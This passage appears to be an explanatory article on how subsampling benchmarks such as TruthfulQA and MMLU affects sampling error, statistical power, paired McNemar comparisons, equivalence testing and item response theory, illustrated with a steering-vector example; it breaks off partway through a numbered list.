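# Statistical power and noise in alignment claims based on subsampled benchmarks

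## Benchmark scores, short tests and the alignment claims built on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model (an AI system that generates text) can do or how it tends to behave. Each question or task is called an item. In the simplest case, a model either passes or fails each item, and its score is the percentage it passes. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as MMLU, a common one with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Others measure behavior that matters for safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, uses both kinds. For example, a paper that proposes a way to make models more honest will typically report a higher score on a test of truthfulness, and a nearly unchanged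 score on a benchmark like MMLU as a sign that the method did no other damage.

Some of these scores come from a small part of the benchmark, such as a hundred items out of several hundred or several thousand. With only a hundred answers, chance can affect the score. How much this matters depends on how the evaluators picked the items, how consistently the model answers, and what the paper concludes from the result.

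*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, which *HalluLens* (2025) still counts among the most highly cited tests of factuality. Each question is one that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the multiple-choice form that appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), one item asks whether tap water is safe to drink and offers three answers. The correct answer is that safety depends on where you live.

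The marking rule affects what a score means. When models write their own answers, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A model that gave that reply to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also measured how informative the answers were. An intervention that only makes a model more evasive can therefore raise its truthfulness score.

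### Why evaluators shorten benchmarks

The most obvious reason to limit testing is cost. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cite a cost of more than 10,000 dollars, or 4,000 GPU hours, to run one model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can cost thousands of dollars for a single benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found costs that high for some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that overall benchmarking costs rose even as the cost of running a model fell. The evaluators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran each model once. They followed the earlier OSWorld, whose use of single runs they attribute to the expense and to an expectation that results would vary little between runs.

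Developers also want to test more than once. During training they save intermediate copies of a model, called checkpoints, and a short test lets them check many of these for problems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built short versions of eight safety benchmarks. They propose using these to monitor checkpoints, compare training interventions and catch changes after minor updates.

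Steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, multiplies the work further. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, commonly by comparing activations on honest and dishonest texts. They express this direction as another list of numbers, the steering vector. While the model runs, they multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at a chosen layer. The effect is often uneven. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that high strengths degrade the text, and that steering has a strong effect on some prompts but no effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

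Every combination of layer and steering strength has to be tested. Twenty layers and five strengths make 100 combinations, which require 81,700 answers on the whole of TruthfulQA or 10,000 on a hundred items. Studies that compare methods need even larger grids. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) crosses eight target behaviours with four steering methods, four models and four capability benchmarks, for a total of 512 steered scores for side effects alone.

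Short tests can save less than they appear to. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for compressing benchmarks, counts the cost of building and updating a short test as well as running it, and notes that fewer model calls do not establish a lower total cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, leaves open in its *Best Practice* (2026) whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. It does advise evaluators to work out in advance, where they can, how many items they need.

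### Three ways to build a short test

A short test is a subset of a benchmark's items used in place of the whole benchmark. Researchers usually want to know the full score, which is the score the model would get on all the items.

The simplest method is to draw items at random. Stratified sampling refines this by drawing about the same number from each subject, so that no subject is left out by chance. Standard probability theory applies directly to random samples, without a theory of how models answer questions, but small samples give imprecise estimates.

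Evaluators can also choose the items once and give the same ones to every model. They base the choice on the recorded answers of calibration models, which have already taken the full benchmark. An item that nearly all of these models pass, or nearly all fail, does little to distinguish between models. If each calibration model tends to pass or fail the same forty items together, one of those items can represent all forty, with forty times the weight. Maia Polo and colleagues refined the choice with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each answer from a model's ability and the item's difficulty and discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. They released 100-item versions of the benchmarks they studied, including TruthfulQA. The method assumes that a new model passes and fails items in roughly the same patterns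 as the calibration models, an assumption that needs checking when a vector has been added to the new model's activations.

Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. It estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, administers the item that would be most informative at that level, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that roughly ten items chosen this way recovered the scores on several individual safety benchmarks. In studies of interventions, however, the steered and unsteered models may answer different questions, which would rule out comparing them item by item.

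### A steered model gains five points

Suppose a team builds a steering vector for truthfulness and tests one model with and without it on the 100-item version of TruthfulQA, marking each item simply as a pass or a fail. The steered model scores 65 and the unsteered model 60. The individual answers look like this:

| | Unsteered model passes | Unsteered model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steered model passes** | 55 | 10 | 65 |
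| **Steered model fails** | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The steered version passed 10 items that the unsteered version failed, and it failed 5 that the unsteered version passed. These 15 are called discordant items, and they account for the whole difference between the two scores. On each of the other 85 items, both versions passed or both failed.

### Describing chance error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment and its questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen pool. A different hundred questions from the same pool would have given the same model a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such a score. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score; if many teams repeated the exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true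 value.

Miller illustrates the point with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test of 164 questions, but the interval runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon, so this larger lead is weaker evidence of a real difference.

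The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the intervention did nothing, but that probability also depends on how plausible an effect was before the test.

Power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. If steering raises the full score by five points, power is the probability that the planned test will detect the increase. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and a study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it would detect with that probability. When power is low, a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence against an effect, because that result was likely whether or not the effect existed.

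*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation in benchmark scores. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise remains even when a model's answers are perfectly repeatable. In Wang's example, one such model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, but this difference does not reliably show that the second is better. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

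Wang also counts the randomness of training as a source of prediction noise. In alignment work, it is worth separating out as run noise, the variation that appears when a team retrains the model or rebuilds the steering vector with a different random seed (the number that sets a computer's random choices). A team that builds one vector and tests it once cannot measure run noise.

Part of the data noise cancels if both models answer the same questions. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had an easier exam. The ten-point difference means more if both took the same exam. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two models' results on each item. In the steering example, that means working from the 10 gains and 5 losses, which readers can't do if a paper reports only "65 versus 60".

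### Four claims that need different evidence

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test alone. The steering example can be interpreted in at least four ways.

One claim is that the steered model scores about 65, which could refer to either of two targets. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. For TruthfulQA, it is also not clear what wider universe the 817 questions represent, because Lin and colleagues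 wrote 437 of them by discarding those that the language model GPT-3 consistently got right, then wrote 380 more without that filter. A short test also requires an inference from 100 items to all 817. If the evaluators drew the 100 at random, a standard error measures the uncertainty in that inference. If they used a selection method, the claim also needs evidence that the method reproduces full scores for models like this one. The method may also weight items unequally, in which case its estimate may differ from the plain count of passes.

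A second claim is that the steered model ranks above the unsteered one. The absolute level of the scores hardly matters here, because a test that scores every model three points too high still ranks them correctly. But small errors in both directions can swap two models with close scores, so the relevant quantity is the chance error in the difference between this particular pair. Developers of short tests often report how well a test reproduces the ranking of a whole collection of weak and strong models, which is much easier than ranking a model against a lightly modified copy of itself.

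The third claim, that the intervention changed behaviour, is about cause and effect. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, then the vector changed the outcome on 15 items, and no statistics are needed to show it. The broader and more interesting claim is that this kind of steering makes the model more truthful, on questions outside the hundred and with vectors that other teams might build. This requires a net gain too large for data noise and prediction noise to explain, and some evidence on run noise, which a single vector cannot supply. It also requires reading the answers, in case the score rose only because they contain fewer claims.

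The last claim is that the intervention did no harm. It usually rests on a capability check, a test meant to show that general performance survived. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when used to steer the model towards honesty, because it also altered neutral text that needed no correction. Most reported losses are far smaller. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of at most 2.25 points on MMLU across 11 models within its main range of intervention strengths, and presents this as evidence that capability was preserved. *MetaSteer* (2026) used the full official test sets of MMLU and TruthfulQA for its check and describes the changes on MMLU as generally small.

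Whether a two-point loss is harmless depends on how the model will be used, and researchers ought to decide this before seeing the result. They can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence that any loss is small. A real difference is easier to miss with fewer items, so a team that wanted a reassuring result could get one most of the time by asking only twenty questions.

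In the table, steering gains 10 truthfulness items and loses 5, a net gain of five points on a hundred items. If a capability check had shown the reverse, many researchers would call the five-point drop noise. If that drop is noise, so is the gain in truthfulness, because both results come from the same number of items and the same 15 discordant answers.

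## Sampling error and statistical power with few questions

Whether a net gain of five items in a hundred deserves attention depends on how much the result could vary by chance. If each item is marked pass or fail, a few short formulas give this variation from the number of items, the pass rate and, when comparing two models, how often one passes an item that the other fails.

### The standard error of one score

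Write 1 for each item the model passes and 0 for each item it fails, so that the score is the average of these numbers. Suppose the model would pass a share p of all the questions the evaluators could have drawn. The result on a single random item then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

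standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 60% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Items | Example | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | a quick check | 9.8 | 41% to 79% (19 either way) |
| 100 | a typical short test | 4.9 | 50% to 70% (10 either way) |
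| 570 | ten items from each MMLU subject | 2.1 | 56% to 64% (4 either way) |
| 817 | all of TruthfulQA | 1.7 | 56.6% to 63.4% (3.4 either way) |
| 14,042 | all of MMLU | 0.4 | 59.2% to 60.8% (0.8 either way) |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

### The benchmark or the questions behind it

The table assumes that the items come from an unlimited pool. If a team only wants to estimate the full score on TruthfulQA, its uncertainty is smaller, because it has already scored 100 of the 817 items and only the other 717 are unknown. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the size of the benchmark and n is the number of items sampled. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the correction to comparisons of AI agents and reports that it reduces the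 standard error by 5% for a test on a tenth of the benchmark and by 29% for a test on half of it. For 100 of TruthfulQA's 817 items, the correction narrows the interval from ±9.6 points to ±9.0. If all 817 items are tested, the interval has zero width because there is no sampling error.

*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) writes the total error as the sum of two parts. The first is the difference between the scores on the short test and the full benchmark, and the second is the difference between the benchmark score and the score on the wider population of questions. In the example, the variances of these parts are 21.1 and 2.9 squared points, which add up to the 24.0 (4.9 squared) of the uncorrected formula. Running all of TruthfulQA removes the first part but leaves the second, which produces the margin of 3.4 points either way in the table.

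Researchers disagree about when the second part matters. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed benchmark as the proper target for reporting a score on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population as the target when the problems stand in for a broader class of tasks. Wang is stricter and would ignore the choice of questions only when those exact questions are the goal, as in a driving test with a published question list. Wang's view usually fits alignment claims, which concern truthfulness in general rather than 817 particular misconceptions, so they need the uncorrected formula. The correction suits the narrower claim that a short test reproduces the full score.

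### Comparing two models on the same items

In the steering example from the previous section, the steered model passed 65 items and the unsteered model passed 60. If the two models had been tested on different sets of 100 items, the errors in their scores would be independent and the variances would add. The standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from an 8-point loss to an 18-point gain.

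Both versions answered the same items, however. Score each item +1 if only the steered model passes it, −1 if only the unsteered model does, and 0 if they agree. The mean of these numbers is the net difference, δ. Their squares are 1 on discordant items and 0 elsewhere, so the mean square is simply the share of discordant items, d. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance, and so

standard error of the difference = √((d − δ²) / n)

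With d = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the standard error is √(0.1475 / 100), or 3.8 points. The interval now runs from a 2.5-point loss to a 12.5-point gain. Pairing removes two-thirds of the variance without adding questions, but the interval still includes zero.

The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models agree. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 points in a paired one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that pairing cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. Pairing should help more when one model is a light modification of the other. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) put the discordant share at around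 10% for models optimized to run more efficiently, though strong steering may well change more answers than that.

The usual paired test for pass-or-fail items is McNemar's (1947), which ignores the 85 items on which the two versions agree. If steering had no effect on average, each of the other 15 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The chance of ten or more heads in 15 tosses is 15%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so the p-value is about 0.30.

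If the same rates held on all 817 items, the steered version would gain 82 items and lose 41, and the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.0003. The effect would still be five points, but the evidence for it would be strong rather than negligible.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they want to know only whether a model got worse. This halves the p-value, to 0.15 in the hundred-item example. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers chose the direction before they saw the data.

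Statistical software also offers a chi-square approximation to the exact test, and the choice between them can change whether a result near p = 0.05 counts as significant. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items. A hundred-item test of a lightly modified model will usually have fewer than that.

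The coin-toss arithmetic also means that a result needs at least six discordant items to reach p < 0.05. If five discordant items all favour the steered model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031. On a 25-item test, six items are 24 points, so no smaller difference in the raw scores can be significant. On a 100-item test, a six-point gain is significant only if steering turns no correct answers into wrong ones. If it loses five items this way, as in the example, it has to gain 15, for a net difference of ten points.

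### How many items a comparison needs

To plan a test, researchers turn the formula round. They want the true effect to lie far enough from zero that most random samples will still show it as significant. The threshold for significance lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, 80% of samples will land past the threshold. Miller derives the resulting number of items, which for single pass-or-fail answers is

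n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a five-point effect with 15% discordant items, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 463 items. The exact McNemar test has slightly less power than the formula assumes. In Kotawala's simulations, its typical power was 76%, compared with 79% for the approximate test, so a careful team would add a few dozen items. Miller's full formula has further terms that shrink when the model answers each item several times.

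With 100 items, the exact test would detect a true five-point effect about one time in five. If 15% of items are discordant, the minimum detectable effect is 10.4 points with 100 items, 4.5 with 570, 3.8 with all of TruthfulQA and 0.9 with all of MMLU. The calculation gives no minimum detectable effect for 25 items, because 15% of 25 is fewer than the six discordant items needed for significance.

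These figures are sensitive to the share of discordant items. Kotawala works through a comparison with the same two scores, 65% and 60%, but between models whose answers correlate only weakly, which implies that about 33% of items are discordant. That comparison needs 1,028 items. Kotawala also warns that three common power calculators return the number of items for one arm of an unpaired study, so a user who then applies the textbook adjustment for pairing gets 515, about half the number required.

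Items on which the two models agree do not affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, and describe a way to cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the items that did flip. A test shortened this way can detect damage with fewer questions, but its percentages no longer estimate the benchmark score, because removing items on which the models agree makes every difference look larger.

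Small test sets were a problem in language research before today's chatbots. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. They compared the minimum detectable effect of each test with the average improvement that papers had claimed on it:

| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
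|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest test sets, a typical claimed improvement was much too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and noted that low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

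The gaps that interest people are still often too small for benchmarks to detect reliably. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, 11 fell short of the conventional standard of 80% power at the 5% level, including all seven with gaps of two points or less and none with gaps above five points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten fell short of that standard. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and found that gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between adjacent models were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis could not use a paired test, which might have separated some of these models.

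A few safety-related papers do report the smallest effects they could have detected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning, used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs for each candidate bias and tabulated the minimum detectable effects for McNemar's test. The effects it detected averaged 3.4 points, and a test with 100 pairs would have missed most effects of that size.

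### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume independent items, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, translations of one problem into several languages, or copies of one template filled with different numbers. A model that misreads a passage can fail every question about it, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Its square equals the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for every two different items in the same group, counted in both orders. Each term is the product of the two items' differences from the mean score, divided by n², where n is the total number of items. If the items in a group tend to pass or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always do, each group counts as a single item.

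Miller found that the adjustment ranged from trivial to large on results from Anthropic's models. For RACE-H, a set of school reading tests, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times, so those questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

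To plan a test, survey statisticians multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this works on actual evaluations. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Scores on tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals stayed as narrow as before and contained the true score only about half the time.

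Correcting for the groups afterwards only partly solved this. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%, because ten groups are too few to estimate well how much groups vary. Qiu got closer to 95% by estimating ρ from separate pilot data. The textbook formula also underpredicted the growth in error by 13 to 21% until Qiu added finite-population terms to account for the test drawing a large share of a small set of templates. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

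In a paired comparison, clustering affects the standard error only if the differences between the two models' scores cluster. Kotawala found that they usually did so very little across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. But one pair of models owed its 6.6-point gap mainly to a few subjects, which raised the number of items needed to establish that gap from 432 to 13,621. Steering could easily produce the same pattern, for example by correcting answers about health but not law. If differences within TruthfulQA's 38 categories had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error on all 817 items would be 42% larger than the simple formula gives. On a random hundred items it would be only 4% larger, because each category would contribute two or three items. This adjustment is needed for claims about new kinds of questions, but not for estimating the benchmark's own score from items drawn individually at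 random.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should not use this approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of evaluations with known pass rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, nominal 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

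For a score in the middle of the range, that shortfall hardly matters next to an error of ten points either way. It matters more for scores near 0% or 100%, where safety results often lie. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 100), which is zero, and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 100 answers had proved that the model is never unsafe.

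The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) of p. If there are no failures in 100 questions, the interval still includes a true rate of 3%, because the observed rate of 0% is within 3.3 percentage points of it.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The calculation starts with all pass rates between 0 and 100% equally plausible, then updates on the results. After s passes and f fails, the updated distribution for the pass rate is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. Standard software computes both kinds of interval in a line of code.

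| Unsafe answers in 100 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 40 | 30% to 50% | 31% to 50% | 31% to 50% |

The rule of three estimates the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. This limit is slightly lower than the upper limits in the table because it puts the whole 5% on one side. A hundred answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such answers, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

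Extreme scores also limit what a comparison can show. If the unsteered model already refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests, a perfect intervention can fix only three. Three discordant items are too few to reach significance, so the test cannot demonstrate an improvement. To detect one, researchers would need harder requests or a much larger sample.

### Showing that an intervention did no harm

A capability check should use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that there is a difference rather than that there is none. With a margin of two points, the researchers start by assuming that the true difference is at least two points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss that large and the other to rule out a gain that large. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −2 and +2.

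This takes many more items than the truthfulness comparison. Suppose steering has no average effect on capability and 15% of items are discordant. For an 80% chance of passing both tests, each can fail by chance only 10% of the time, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. This requires (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 3,200 items.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of such sample-size requirements for compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. Its formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives each one-sided test 80% power but leaves only about a 60% chance of passing both. At 15% discordance, the formula yields about 2,320 items. This is the right number for a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model is less than two points worse. A capability check often needs to show only non-inferiority, because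 it isn't a problem if steering improves MMLU.

Both numbers assume that the true loss is zero. If steering causes a one-point loss, the non-inferiority test has to distinguish that from a two-point loss, which takes about 9,300 items. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of items needed.

A hundred-item check falls far short of this. Even if the two versions tied, with 15 discordant items the 90% interval would extend 6.4 points in each direction, so the result could not rule out a six-point loss. At the same rate of discordance, the interval around a tie would extend 2.7 points in each direction with 570 items and about half a point with all of MMLU.

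The margin needs a justification, and papers choose it in different ways. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a two-point margin in advance because its 2,000 items could not support a smaller one, and it advises users for whom errors have serious consequences to choose a tighter one. This sensibly avoids a test that the study could not pass, but it does not show that a two-point loss is harmless. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, reports that its effects fell within seven points of zero. It also discloses that a reviewer suggested this margin, that the researchers adopted it after seeing the main results, and that nobody had shown seven points to be negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support, so readers can apply their own standard. This approach would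 suit short capability checks well, since a hundred items can support a modest claim such as "we can rule out a loss of more than seven points."

With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, and all met the paper's definition of equivalence, which used a generous margin of ten points.

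Public comparisons between compressed models and their originals are usually too imprecise to show either equivalence or a significant difference. Singh examined 1,707 of them. In the older and larger group, 5% showed equivalence within two points, 26% showed a significant difference, and 69% showed neither. In a newer group from one vendor, 78% showed neither. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had left performance essentially intact, and none stated a margin in advance.

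A model's behaviour can also change without changing its average score. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the models had passed different items. This may be acceptable for a general capability score, but it is more worrying in a safety benchmark, where a model could start refusing ten requests for insults and start answering ten requests for weapons instructions, and its score would stay the same.

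## How item response theory selects questions and estimates a full score

A raw score counts a question that nearly every model gets right as much as one that only the strongest models get right. Item response theory also takes into account which questions a model passed. Evaluators can use it to choose questions for a short test and to predict the model's answers to the questions they left out. Human exams such as the SAT and GRE relied on it long before researchers applied it to language models.

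### The two-parameter logistic model

Most of the methods below build on the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which gives the probability that a language model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. If an item has b = 1 and a = 1.5, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass it with probabilities of 18%, 50% and 82%. If a is only 0.5, the probabilities are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item hardly separates the three models.

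A model that always gives the same answer to the same question either passes an item or fails it, so 18% means that it passes about 18% of the items with these parameters.

"Ability" is a label for whatever single quantity best explains the differences between the calibration models. On TruthfulQA, it might reflect general capability more than honesty. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fit the 2PL to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass, and call θ "safety ability". One of the six is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, where they count a correct answer as unsafe. A model can therefore have a high safety ability on WMDP because it knows little biology.

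Other versions of the formula have fewer or more parameters. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses, adds a floor for lucky guesses, since even a weak model should answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. A fourth parameter can add a ceiling below 100%. Maia Polo and colleagues instead allow for up to 15 abilities and give each item a separate discrimination for each ability.

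### Fitting the model to a table of answers

Calibration starts from a table with a row for each calibration model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Given abilities and item parameters, the 2PL assigns a probability to the observed entry in each cell. If answers are independent once ability is known, the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the table. Fitting finds parameters that make this likelihood high.

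Neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known at the start. If the abilities were known, ordinary logistic regression would give each item's a and b, and if the item parameters were known, each model's answers would give its ability. The expectation-maximization algorithm starts with provisional item parameters, calculates how plausible each ability is for each model, refits the item parameters accordingly, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used this approach, while other teams used Bayesian methods for the same purpose. Analysts also have to fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged. They typically give abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

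Each item's parameters are estimated from only one answer per calibration model. Kipnis and colleagues used more than 5,000 models, and they doubt that the 395 models in tinyBenchmarks are enough to estimate up to 15 abilities, which requires up to 16 parameters per item. They also acknowledge that many of their own models are modified versions of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

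Calibrating a new item normally requires answers from many models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead predict an item's difficulty from its text. They use a language model to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fit a linear formula that converts the list into a difficulty. Across 22 datasets, this "amortized" calibration fitted the answers about as well as ordinary calibration. It uses the Rasch model, so it can't identify the items that discriminate best. Richer item response models did not predict answers any better in this study, which Truong and colleagues attribute to having answers from only 172 models for calibration.

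### Which items are most informative

Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item narrows down a model's ability. For the 2PL it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information in a test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. Here are three invented items and a model with an ability of 0:

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance of passing | Information |
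|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 50% | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 98% | 4 × 0.018 = 0.07 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 |

Item B discriminates sharply, but it is too easy for the model, which is almost certain to pass it, so a pass provides very little information. Item C has the right difficulty, but much weaker and much stronger models pass it at nearly the same rate. One answer to item A provides about as much information as 14 answers to items like B or 16 to items like C. A test of 25 items like A would estimate the model's ability with a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for 25 items like C.

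For a model with an ability of −2, the order of items A and B would reverse. The best test therefore depends on the model being tested, so any fixed set of items is a compromise. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed the answers of 12 models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. By the standard formula, 44% of the items carried almost no information about a model in the middle of the ability range, and 88% carried almost none about the strongest model.

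### Anchor items and predicted answers in tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues do not select items for their information. They look for items that can stand in for the rest of the benchmark:

1. They fit the IRT model to the calibration data, so that a short list of numbers (the discriminations and the difficulty) describes each item.
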